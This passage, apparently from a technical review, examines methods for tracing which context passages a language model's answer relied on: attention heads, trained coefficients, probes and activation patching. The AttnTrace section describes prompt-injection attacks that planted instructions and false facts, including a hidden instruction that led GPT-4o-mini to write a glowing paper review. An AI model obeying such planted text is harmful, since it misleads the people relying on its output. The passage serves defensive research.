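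But gating creates a new way to misread attention. The gate acts after the weighted sum, so a head can put 90% of its attention on the policy page while a gate of 0.01 removes nearly all of the result. An attention map of a gated model looks cleaner than one of an ungated model, but it could be just as misleading unless the investigator multiplies each weight by the gate as well as by the value vector.

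If every later token gave a passage a weight of exactly zero in every head and layer, none of its content could have reached the answer. Its presence might still have affected the answer, because Elastic-Softmax applies its filter after the ordinary softmax. The passage's scores would therefore still have lowered the weights of the other tokens, just as a sink does. Few passages are likely to go entirely unattended, since about 40% of weights are above zero.

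In all of these designs, content can still move between tokens before the answer forms, and none of them shows whether the model would have written "30 days" without the page. Fu and colleagues judged their design by the quality of the model's predictions and by how much attention fell on the first token. To show that removing sinks makes attention better evidence of use, researchers would have to train matched models with and without sinks, remove passages from their contexts, and compare how well attention predicts the change in the answers.

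## Are some attention heads better evidence than others?

A language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters has about a thousand attention heads. The simplest way to turn their weights into a single score for a passage is to average them all, which works for some models and fails badly for others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, gives an example of a failure. Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, used a report of an American football game to answer a question about Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. As it wrote that he had made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards, one head in layer 19 put high attention on exactly those three numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to unrelated parts. The average over all heads was highest for a token with no apparent connection to the answer.

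If only some heads retrieve content from the context, an investigator would do better to examine only those heads, but finding them is difficult.

### Heads that copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for heads that copy text from the context into the answer. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. In one needle, the best activity for a sunny day in San Francisco was eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. They counted a head as copying a token if the head's highest attention weight fell on a token in the needle and the model was writing that same token. A head's retrieval score is

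retrieval score = (needle tokens the head copied) / (all tokens in the needle).

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, varying the needle, its position and the length of the surrounding text. Across four model families, only 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45–73% scored zero. They call the high-scoring ones retrieval heads.

An ordinary attention weight shows only which text a head attended to. The retrieval score also requires the model to write that text, which is better evidence that the model used it, but the match could still be a coincidence. Wu and colleagues therefore disabled the top 50 retrieval heads (about 5% of the total). Every model then scored less than half the maximum on finding the needle, while disabling random heads lowered scores much less. On questions about recent news articles, disabling retrieval heads lowered one model's F1 score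 by up to 23.1%. It hardly affected the model's score on exam questions that it answered directly from memory.

When a model failed to find the needle and invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. This suggests checking where the retrieval heads attended when the shop's assistant wrote "30". If they attended to the policy page, the model probably read the number there, though it might not have needed to. Wu and colleagues chose needles that the models could not have known, so their tests don't show what retrieval heads do when the model also remembers the answer. The heads could copy "30" from the page while the model's weights also supply it.

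*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can also overlook heads that find relevant text for a paraphrase or a chain of reasoning, rather than for literal copying. If the assistant turned "30 days" into "about a month", no head would get credit. The original score is still used, for example in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which tries to improve how models handle long contexts by optimizing their retrieval heads.

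### Heads that look back

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, asked instead whether attention could reveal statements that the context does not support. For each head, they compared its attention to the context with its attention to the words the model had already written:

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(answer so far)),

where A is the average weight per token. The ratio is hard to interpret on its own. A head that puts 60% of its attention on a 1,000-token context and 40% on 20 tokens of answer has a ratio of only 0.03, because the answer's tokens get far more attention each.

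Chuang and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on the ratios from all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B. GPT-4o had labeled the unsupported parts of about 3,650 summaries and answers, and people agreed with 97% of its judgments on 70 summaries. A classifier trained on question answering had an AUC of 0.85 on summaries, and one trained on summaries had 0.82 on question answering. Classifiers that used a whole hidden state did about equally well. These figures are for passages whose boundaries were marked in advance. On fixed windows of eight tokens, the AUC fell to 0.66 for the ratio classifier and below 0.60 for the hidden-state classifiers.

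A plain average across heads would cancel part of the signal. In the classifier, more attention to the context from some heads made a statement more likely to be rated as supported, while more from others made it less likely. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the second group helps keep the answer consistent with itself, so those heads need to attend to what the model has already written. The useful information was also spread across many heads. On summaries, the ten heads with the largest coefficients had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the top hundred and 0.85 for all of them.

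However, Lookback Lens is trained on labels for whether the source supports the answer, so an answer that the model recalled from memory counts as "supported" whenever the policy page agrees with it.

### Learning a weight for each head

AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in April 2025, also learns one coefficient per head, but it learns from removals instead of labels for support. For each head *h* and source *s*, it adds up the head's attention to all the tokens of the source and averages this over the tokens of the answer. If we call the result a_h(s), the source's score is

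score(s) = θ₁a₁(s) + θ₂a₂(s) + … + θ_H a_H(s),

where H is the number of heads and θ_h is the coefficient of head *h*. Equal coefficients would give the plain average, and training starts from there:

1. The model answers 2,000 prompts from a training set.
2. For each answer, a program hides a random half of the context by blocking all attention to it, and records the probability of the original answer. It does this 32 times.
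3. The program predicts the result of each removal by adding up the scores of the sources that remain.
4. It adjusts the coefficients so that its predictions correlate as closely as possible with the actual results, after putting the probabilities on the same stretched scale that ContextCite uses.

AT2 needs only the attention weights and the coefficients it has already fitted to score a new answer, while ContextCite has to fit a new set of weights for every answer.

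A model with two heads shows how this can correct the average. Suppose the shop's context contains the policy page and a page about delivery times. Head A copies facts, and head B mostly attends to whichever page came last:

| | Policy page | Delivery page |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from head A | 30% | 5% |
| Attention from head B | 10% | 50% |
| Plain average | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| Score with coefficients 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.095 |

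The average ranks the delivery page first. Suppose the probability of "30 days" is 0.95 with both pages, 0.92 with only the policy page, 0.10 with only the delivery page and 0.09 with neither. The average's predictions for these four cases correlate at 0.64 with the actual results. Moving most of the weight to head A raises the correlation to 0.96 and puts the policy page first. In practice, AT2 learns from thousands of answers, so it gives more weight to heads that generally predict the effects of removing sources.

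Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets, one of news summaries and three of questions with documents. AT2 beat average attention and gradients on both the top-5 log-probability drop and the LDS, and it roughly matched a ContextCite-style formula fitted to each answer with many removals. This held even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the same kind of data as the test. The useful heads were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread throughout Llama-3.1-8B.

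Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model (2,000 × 32). Scoring an answer afterwards takes less than half the time of one run, even when the software has to recompute attention weights it didn't save. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs per answer, so AT2 takes less computation overall after about 2,000 answers. AT2 therefore suits a company that wants to check every answer its assistant gives, but not an auditor with one disputed answer.

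### What removals cannot teach

A score trained on removals can miss the same things that removals miss. In the shop with two copies of the rule, head A might attend almost entirely to the policy page. But removing either page has the same effect, so training on an example like this would make AT2 rely less on head A and more on heads that attend to both pages equally. If such examples are rare, AT2 may still rely on head A and identify the copy that the model read. The usual measures would not score AT2 higher for this, since they are based on removals too. Trinh and colleagues found that the log-probability drop and the LDS tend to favor methods related to leave-one-out, and that their own measure, which controls what the model already knows, ranked attribution methods differently.

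Answers from memory are another problem for AT2. Its training rewards correlation between its predictions and the changes in probability, and doubling every score would leave that correlation the same. AT2 can therefore rank the passages behind an answer, but training does not tie the size of a score to the size of an effect. Some passage will rank first even if the model would have written "30 days" without any documents. An investigator can check for this by running the model once more without the top-ranked passage.

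Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two further limits. AT2 adds up separate contributions, so it ignores interactions between parts of the context. Attention also helps produce the probabilities of all the possible tokens, not just the one the software picks. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it has probably attended to text relevant to both, so a passage about dogs could get a high score for the answer "cat".

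### When copies share the attention

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of copies. It aims to find text that an attacker has planted in a model's context, and attackers often plant several versions. Because attention weights add up to 1, the versions have to share the attention. If *m* tokens match a query equally well, each can get at most 1/*m* of the attention, so each of five copies gets at most a fifth.

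AttnTrace reduces this competition by measuring attention on 30 random draws, each containing 40% of the passages. If the context has five copies, a draw includes two on average. Within each passage, AttnTrace counts only the five tokens that receive the most attention. These are often full stops. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model gathers a sentence's information there, which fits the view that some sinks store content.

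The tests used Llama-3.1-8B and two kinds of attack. One planted an instruction to give a wrong answer, and the other planted false facts. Each planted its text five times. The table gives each method's precision, the share of its five top-ranked passages that the attacker had planted.

| Method | Planted instructions (three datasets) | Planted false facts (three datasets) | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
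| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 | 19–464 |
| ContextCite | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 | 102–648 |
| Average attention | 0.72–0.81 | 0.75–0.87 | 0.7–3.3 |
| AT2 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.60–0.66 | 1.1–4.0 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 | 5.8–44 |

Leave-one-out did badly, as expected, because removing one of five copies leaves the other four. AT2 was better than average attention at finding instructions but worse at finding false facts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to competition between the copies and to AT2's coefficients not carrying over to new tasks. Competition also affects average attention, so the coefficients are the more likely reason for the reversal. AttnTrace averages over all heads and still did best, so in this test choosing the right tokens and sampling the passages mattered more than choosing the right heads.

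Removing the passages that AttnTrace identified also largely stopped the attacks. In one test with three planted instructions, the attack's success rate fell from 77% to 1%. This is good evidence that the answers depended on those passages as a group, but it doesn't show that the model used every copy. An unused copy would still count as a correct find.

Another of their results makes the high precision harder to interpret. Outsiders can't see the attention weights of closed models such as GPT-5, so Wang and colleagues fed GPT-5's context and answer to Llama-3.1-8B and used Llama's attention instead. Removing the passages that Llama's attention identified cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to 0%. In a similar test, GPT-4o-mini wrote a glowing review of a research paper that contained a hidden instruction to be positive, and Llama's attention identified the instruction. This is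 useful for security, but Llama's attention can only show which text would make the answer likely for a model like Llama, not what happened inside GPT-5. A method can therefore do very well on this test without recording how the original model produced its answer.

### From text to images

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (July 2026) extends the selection of heads to documents with pictures. In each of 90 labeled examples, it replaces the evidence for the answer with text or an image of the same size from another document, and measures how much each head's attention to that position falls. It selects the heads whose attention falls most, averages their attention to each passage or image, and cites any whose average is above a threshold.

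On Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model that reads text and images, the attention method was more accurate than asking the same model to write out its sources. The F1 score rose from 0.49 to 0.60 for text, from 0.62 to 0.78 for images, and from 0.49 to 0.58 for answers that needed both. It also took 2.2 seconds instead of 15.7. When a search system first narrowed down the passages, GPT-5.4 was still much better on text, scoring 0.89 compared with 0.67 for the attention method.

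The most useful heads partly differed between text and images. The top four for text and the top four for images shared only one head, and the top twenty shared eleven. Coefficients learned from text alone could therefore miss heads that matter for a chart.

*MULTATTNATTRIB* describes its way of choosing heads as causal, but the experiment shows only that the evidence affects a head's attention. It doesn't test whether that attention affects the answer. The method also reads the model's attention while the model processes answers supplied by the benchmark. The F1 scores therefore measure how well attention identifies evidence for a given answer, not whether the model used that evidence to produce an answer.

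### Do the chosen heads carry over to another model?

Wu and colleagues found that retrieval scores had a correlation above 0.8 between a base model and versions developed from it, such as a chat model, but below 0.1 between different families. Different families may still retrieve information in the same way, because a head's position, such as head 4 in layer 19, doesn't determine its function, and separately trained models can perform the same function in different heads. But a list of heads or coefficients from one family can't simply be reused for another. A company that fine-tunes its model may be able to keep its AT2 coefficients, while one that switches to a new family would have to repeat the 64,000 runs.

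Chuang and colleagues tried to transfer a classifier from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B, a larger model of the same family. They ran both models on the same texts and fitted a formula that predicts the smaller model's 1,024 lookback ratios from the larger model's 1,600. The smaller model's classifier then worked on the larger model, but less well than one trained on the larger model itself. On question answering, its AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.93. *LEMON* (2026) takes on the harder task of training a monitor on attention maps so that it can work on new models without retraining.

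*RCStat* (2025) instead chooses heads separately for each text, using a score computed from the attention in that text. It has no coefficients to transfer, and its choice of heads adapts to unfamiliar inputs. However, that choice lacks the support AT2's coefficients have from training, where attention in the favored heads predicted the effects of removing text.

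## Can a probe tell whether an answer came from the document or from memory?

Attention scores rank the passages in the context but don't show whether the model needed any of them, so researchers have also looked for signs of recall in the hidden states. When the shop's assistant writes "30 days", its hidden states may differ depending on whether it copied the number from the policy page or recalled it. To check, an investigator trains a probe to distinguish the hidden states of many copied answers from those of many recalled ones. This requires answers whose source the investigator already knows, and finding them is the hardest step.

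### How a probe works

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts both until p is close to 1 for answers from the document and close to 0 for answers from memory. The language model does not change. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For the state (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so p is 0.88 and the probe classifies the answer as coming from the document.

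The investigator then tests the probe on new examples. If it does well, the property is decodable, meaning that the probe can recover it from the hidden states. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding more than this. The model may never use what the probe finds, because hidden states can contain information left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have found something that tends to accompany the property rather than the property itself.

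### Decodable information that the model does not use

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave the wrong value out of about 50 possibilities. A probe trained on the last layer's hidden states recovered the right value in 74% of these cases. A hidden state can therefore contain a value that the model doesn't output, so finding "30 days" in one wouldn't show that the policy page produced the answer.

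Information can also affect a model's answer when probes recover little of it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined models that count objects in images. Replacing the hidden states of some middle-layer tokens changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from those tokens. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a piece of information had no effect.

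In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch between the features a probe relies on and those that affect the model's answer. Their probe predicts whether a model will call a statement true or false. To find the features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of simpler features. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's weights, and again by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's choice. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13–27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

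Two checks address part of this problem. In a control task, the investigator gives the examples random labels and trains the probe again. Selectivity is the difference in accuracy:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

A probe that scores 0.95 on the real labels and 0.90 on the random ones has a selectivity of only 0.05, so it may succeed because it can fit almost any labels. However, a control task does not detect a misleading cue. If all the answers from documents are longer, shuffling the labels also removes their link with length, so a probe that only measures length would still have high selectivity.

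The other check, amnesic probing, removes what the probe found and lets the model continue:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w.

In the two-number example, h · w is 2.5 and ‖w‖² is 5, so the state (1.5, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 1.0). After this removal, h′ · w is always 0, so the probe gives every state the same result. If the model's answer changes, the removed information probably mattered to it. The information may have mattered even if the answer stays the same, because the model may hold another copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues add that removal can leave some of the information behind or damage something else.

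Even a clear effect can be hard to interpret. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a small model at a stage of training when it chose the right name less often than chance. A probe could detect from the hidden states whether a name had been repeated, which suggested that this information was causing the errors. Subtracting it should then have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 0.230.

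These objections apply somewhat differently to a probe for an answer's source, because the model doesn't need to use a record of where its answer came from for the probe to work. Copying from a document might leave a trace that has no further effect, but the trace would still be good evidence if it appeared whenever the model copied and only then. Barez and colleagues also accept probes as detectors but reject them as explanations. The main questions for a source probe are therefore whether its training labels are right and whether something other than the source could explain its success.

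### Learning from conflicts

When a document contradicts a model's memory, researchers can use the model's answer to label which source it came from. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, first asked a model to complete statements such as one about Elvis Presley's citizenship. They then put a false statement, that he was a citizen of Japan, before the same incomplete sentence. They labeled the answer as coming from the context if the model wrote "Japan" and from memory if it repeated its original answer, and they discarded all other answers.

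They trained probes on most types of fact and tested them on the remaining types. The best accuracy was 87%, for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on the first token scored about 50%. This was a useful control because the first token comes before the false claim, so its hidden state can't contain information about the claim. The probes therefore couldn't identify the source from the subject's name alone.

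In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to detect conflicts between a document and the model's memory, and another to predict which source the model would use. The first reached about 90% accuracy on Llama-3-8B and did best at layer 14 of 32, while the second did best at layer 16. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model detects a conflict before it selects a source. An operator could use such probes to flag an answer before the customer sees it.

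But a conflict gives a probe an easy cue, because an answer from the context repeats a word in the prompt and an answer from memory usually does not. A probe could learn to detect that the model is about to repeat something, without learning anything else about the source. Tests that rely on conflicts also leave out the case that matters most for the shop, where the policy page and the model's memory agree. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the two sources are hard to tell apart when they mostly agree. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), which uses the same labels as Tighidet and colleagues, also depends on the sources disagreeing.

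### Leaving the model only one source

Brink and colleagues avoided conflicts by building a dataset, AttriWiki, in which each answer has only one likely source:

1. They took passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and selected up to three names from each, leaving out numbers and exact dates.
2. They tested whether the model could produce each name from memory, using three kinds of prompt. One was a plain question. Another was a dialogue in which Alice can't remember the name and Bob supplies it. If the model succeeded on any of the three, they counted the name as known.
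3. If the model knew the name, a second model removed every mention of it from the passage, so the answer had to come from memory. If the model didn't know the name, it stayed in the passage and the second model removed a different name, so that both kinds of passage had something missing.
4. They added the beginning of a sentence that called for the name, let the model complete it, and recorded the hidden states at the first token the model generated and at the last token of the name.

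This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Brink and colleagues kept all the examples from each article together, so no probe was tested on an article used to train it.

They compared three probes. The simplest was linear and used only the last layer. The second was also linear but used a weighted average of all the layers, h̄ = α₁h₁ + … + α_L h_L, and learned the weights α along with *w*. The third replaced the linear formula with a small neural network. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two sources, across the three models.

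| Probe | First generated token | Last token of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last layer | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Linear, all layers | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Small network, all layers | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

The wording of the passages was partly related to the source of the answer. Passages that still included the name had more phrases like "born in", while those that required memory had more general words like "countries". Classifiers given only the passage text scored 0.65–0.67, better than guessing but far below the probes.

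However, these classifiers had access to the passage but not the model's answer. In AttriWiki, the answer appears in the passage only if it came from the context, not from memory. A program that searched the passage for the answer should therefore also do well, without using hidden states. The high scores show only that a probe can detect from hidden states whether the passage contains the answer.

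Brink and colleagues' tests on other datasets help narrow this down. These tests all used the linear probe over all layers at the first generated token.

| Test | Model knows the answer | Answer appears in a passage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | no | yes | 92–99% classified as context |
| WebQuestions, no passage | yes | no | 95–99% classified as memory |
| Known fact with an unrelated passage | yes | no | 92% classified as memory |
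| Known fact with a decoy passage | yes | yes, in an unrelated statement | 72% classified correctly |
| Known fact with its own passage | yes | yes | 87% classified as context |

The probe's accuracy of 0.92 to 0.99 on SQuAD and WebQuestions shows that it works on new kinds of text. A program that only checked whether there was a passage would get a perfect score on both, but the test with unrelated passages rules out that the probe is only doing this. It still classified 92% of the answers in that test as memory.

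The decoy test is the most informative. The model knows the answer, and an unrelated passage happens to contain the same words. A program that only searched the passage for the answer would be wrong every time. The linear probe's accuracy fell to 72%, so it partly relies on repeated words but also detects something else. The small neural network did little better than chance (54%), even though it had scored slightly higher than the linear probe on AttriWiki. Some of the results counted as errors may be correct, since seeing the words in the passage might have helped the model recall the answer. Brink and colleagues also didn't check that every decoy passage was irrelevant.

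Brink and colleagues also tested their probe, without retraining it, on conflicts like those of Tighidet and colleagues. On all three models, it had a higher macro-F1 than the older probe, which was trained on conflicts: 0.77 compared with 0.64 on Llama, 0.81 with 0.75 on Mistral and 0.79 with 0.76 on Qwen. They conclude that training without conflicts is preferable. But their probe also used all the layers at the first generated token, while the older one used one layer at the last token of the prompt, and either difference could explain part of the improvement. On facts about companies and products, which AttriWiki barely covers, their probe did worse than the older one on Qwen (0.63 compared with 0.76).

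### What happens when the model draws on the wrong source

Brink and colleagues used the probe to test whether errors are more common when a model relies on the wrong source. They paired known facts with unrelated passages and unknown facts with the right passages, so that only one source could help with each question. When a question required memory but the probe classified the answer as coming from the passage, the error rate was up to about 70% higher. When a question required the passage but the probe classified the answer as coming from memory, it was about 30% higher. These are relative increases, so an error rate of 20% would rise to 34% in the first case and 26% in the second.

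Part of this link is expected, because a name copied from an unrelated passage will almost always be wrong, so any detector of copying would show it. Many errors also occurred when the probe indicated the right source. A model can use the policy page and still get its content wrong, so a probe for the source can't replace a check of the answer.

The method also has practical limits. Each model needs its own probe, and retraining the model often means collecting new data and retraining the probe. Adding Qwen cost only 2.33 dollars in fees for the second model and took up to about ten hours on one graphics processor. A bigger problem is that the probe needs a specific name to examine. Brink and colleagues report that it performs poorly on more natural text, such as a policy summary in which no single word expresses the disputed claim.

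### When the document and memory both contain the answer

When a fact was in both the passage and the model's memory, such as the large chain's refund period, the probe classified 87% of answers as coming from the context. Brink and colleagues take this to mean that the models mostly relied on the passage. They point out that this result also rules out the explanation that the probe only detects whether the model has a fact in memory.

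No one knows the right answers for this test, though, and the training data doesn't determine what the probe should do. Suppose a hidden state contains a number *c* that is 1 if the model copies from the page and 0 if it doesn't, and a number *m* that is 1 if the model recalls the fact. The training examples include copying without recall and recall without copying, but never both. Three different probes could then fit them equally well:

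| Sum that the probe computes | p(context), copying only | p(context), recall only | p(context), both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6c − 3 | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 3 − 6m | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 3c − 3m | 95% | 5% | 50% |

The first probe detects copying, the second detects the absence of recall, and the third compares the two. No test on single-source examples could tell them apart. If the real probe works like the first, it would classify nearly every copied answer as context, even if the model always recalls the fact too. The 87% result fits that explanation as well as the one Brink and colleagues prefer.

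Some of the 87% could also be due to repetition, because the passage contains the answer in every one of these cases and the decoy test showed that repeated words push the probe towards "context". To validate the probe, researchers would need cases where both sources are available and independent evidence shows which one the model used.

### Comparing hidden states with and without the document

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, also study documents that agree with what the model may remember. They call their method Computational Reality Monitoring, after the psychological term for how people distinguish things they perceived from things they imagined. It runs the model once with the document and once without, and compares the hidden states of the last token. At each layer ℓ, it computes

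score(ℓ) = (h_ℓ with the document − h_ℓ without it) · v_ℓ.

The vector v_ℓ is the direction in which these differences vary most across 100 examples, so the score measures how far the document moved the hidden state in that direction. A classifier then combines the scores from 10 to 23 layers, depending on the model, with a few measures of how the output changed. These extra measures added almost nothing.

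The classifier predicts whether the document was probably in the model's training data. Yu and colleagues took 250 Wikipedia passages and labeled those from before March 2017 as "members" of the training data and those from after February 2018 as "non-members". On nine model variants with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. The best of three likelihood baselines, which test whether the text is unusually predictable to the model, scored 0.55 to 0.60.

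The new method's advantage is smaller against a stronger baseline, a classifier that used only the model's final hidden state for the document, with no comparison between two runs. This classifier scored 0.72 to 0.83 and beat the new method on both Llama models. Much of the advantage over the likelihood baselines therefore comes from reading hidden states, although comparing the two runs helped on the other seven models. The figures for individual models need some caution because the AUC for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.778 in the main results but 0.957 in several other comparisons.

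Yu and colleagues ran several controls. Shuffling the labels lowered the AUC to about 0.5, and four different prompts gave similar results. When they chose non-members on the same topics as the members, the AUC changed by less than 0.06 on the three models they tested. The method also worked on excerpts from books, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97.

None of these controls accounts for the age of the text. All nine model variants came out in 2024, so their training data probably includes many Wikipedia passages from after February 2018. If so, many of the passages labeled "non-members" were in the training data, and the classifier may have learned to distinguish older passages from newer ones. A classifier trained only on the wording of the passages could have tested this, but the baselines did not include one.

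On another benchmark, MIMIR, the AUC was 0.48 to 0.55, no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues explain that its members and non-members come from different collections of text, which hides the effect of training. This explanation is not very convincing, because a difference between collections should make the two groups easier to separate. Part of the signal on Wikipedia may instead have come from something other than training, such as the passages' age, that was absent from MIMIR.

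Even if the method worked perfectly, it would not reveal the source of an answer. Yu and colleagues state that a document's presence in the training data makes recall possible, but the model may still take the answer from the copy in its prompt. A model may also remember a fact from elsewhere. If a retailer published a new version of its policy page last week, that version would not be in the training data, but the model could still know the 30-day rule from older ones. The model's answer without the document is more direct evidence of whether memory would have been enough, and the method already requires that run.

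### What else a probe can learn

Probes for other properties have had similar problems. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that a simple classifier could pass a standard test of prompt-injection probes with an AUC of 0.91–0.98, using only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. When they added closely matched harmless cases to the training data, including the same conversations without the injected text, false alarms on such conversations fell from 59% to 17% with the same type of classifier. Similarly, a source probe would be trained on decoys so that repeated words no longer predict the label.

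A probe can also learn which dataset an example came from. If most positive examples come from one collection and most negative ones from another, the probe can separate them by recognizing the collection. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested for this problem in classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a model's internal states. It left out one dataset at a time and checked which features kept their weight in the classifier. Features that lost their weight, or whose effect reversed, had depended on a particular dataset. Some only recognized the formatting of emails or code. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors trained on hidden states did poorly on a different dataset, even one with similar questions. It also found that the leading methods were not clearly better than simple linear probes.

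Some probes do not depend on such cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to recognize what kinds of capability a request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes identified the disguised property correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the stronger text-only classifiers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) checked whether a probe for unsupported answers was actually measuring answer length. Length alone had an AUC of 0.664, but comparing only answers of similar length lowered the probe's AUC only from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explained little of its success.

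*Grounding Probes* ran each finished answer through a separate observer model and applied the probe to the observer's hidden states. The probe's accuracy must therefore come from the text, including how well the documents support the answer, rather than from traces left in the original model as it wrote. The same setup could serve as a control for source probes. If a probe on an observer model identified the source as accurately as a probe on the model that wrote the answer, the original probe's accuracy would not be evidence that it had found a record of how the model produced the answer.

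## Can editing internal states prove that a source mattered?

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information about a document, but not that the information affects the answer. To test for an effect, researchers change the model's internal computation without changing the text in its context. They either copy a state from one run of the model into another or block attention between chosen tokens. An internal edit can block a single route from the document to the answer, whereas removing the document blocks every route.

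### Copying a state between two runs

Researchers call the copying method activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The hidden states reflect many things, including the language, the landmark and the fact that the sentence gives a location. Setting a state to zero removes all of this. Replacing it with the matching state from "The Louvre is in" changes only what differs between the two prompts. If "Paris" then becomes more likely, that state carries information about the landmark.

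In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss used patching to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to cite a document. The procedure is as follows:

1. The model reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", answers a question about Uganda's capital and adds a citation. A program saves its internal states.
2. The model answers the same question with a distractor, a factual sentence of the same form and length about something else. This time it adds no citation.
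3. The model runs on the distractor again, but the program overwrites one state with the saved state from the first run.
4. The program measures how far the model has moved towards citing.

The measurement uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. Van Dort and Heuss subtract the logit of a full stop from the logit of the square bracket that opens a citation, and then calculate

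score = (patched difference − distractor difference) / (relevant difference − distractor difference).

Suppose the difference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the distractor. A difference of 4 means the bracket is about 55 times as probable as the full stop. If patching one state raises the difference from −2 to 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so that state restored half of the change.

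The formula needs two runs that behave differently. If a large chain's assistant answers "30 days" with or without the policy page, the denominator for that answer is close to zero and the score is meaningless. An investigator could use a page that says "14 days" as the second document, but this brings back the conflict with the model's memory that Brink and colleagues objected to. Citing is easier to study because a model can stop citing a document without changing its answer.

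### Necessary or sufficient?

Copying can go in either direction. Copying a state from the relevant run into the distractor run tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behavior. Copying from the distractor run into the relevant run tests whether the original state was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a simple case that the two tests can disagree. Suppose two components feed into a third, which produces the behavior:

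| How the two components combine | Spoil one of them in the relevant run | Restore one of them in the distractor run |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | behavior stops | no effect |
| Either is enough | no effect | behavior returns |

In the bottom row, a test of necessity misses both components, just as leave-one-out misses both copies of the shop's refund rule.

Sufficiency is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a patched state includes everything that earlier layers contributed to it. For example, copying the last token's hidden state at the final layer always fully restores the original prediction, whether the model read the answer in the document or recalled it, because the model computes the prediction from that state alone.

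### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss found that the decision to cite begins with matching names. In the Uganda example, the first layer's feed-forward block adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document, and this information reaches the same word in the question. Swapping the hidden state of "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that this state marks the country as one the document mentions.

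Many attention heads and feed-forward blocks in layers 10 to 20 then contribute. Replacing the output of one head, L15H8 (head 8 in layer 15), with its output from the distractor run removed more than 60% of the citing behavior. Restoring a single head in the distractor run typically recovered only 10–30% of it. We would expect this pattern if several conditions must hold before the model cites. In later layers, components such as head L24H13 raise the logit of the bracket relative to that of the full stop. The measurement can't show whether they encourage a citation or discourage ending the sentence.

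Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's representation of its answer was not among the states that most affected its decision to cite. If citations were faithful, we might expect that representation to be central. They conclude that the model may decide to cite by a rule of thumb that runs alongside answering. This fits the planting experiments, in which a few copied words could change a citation.

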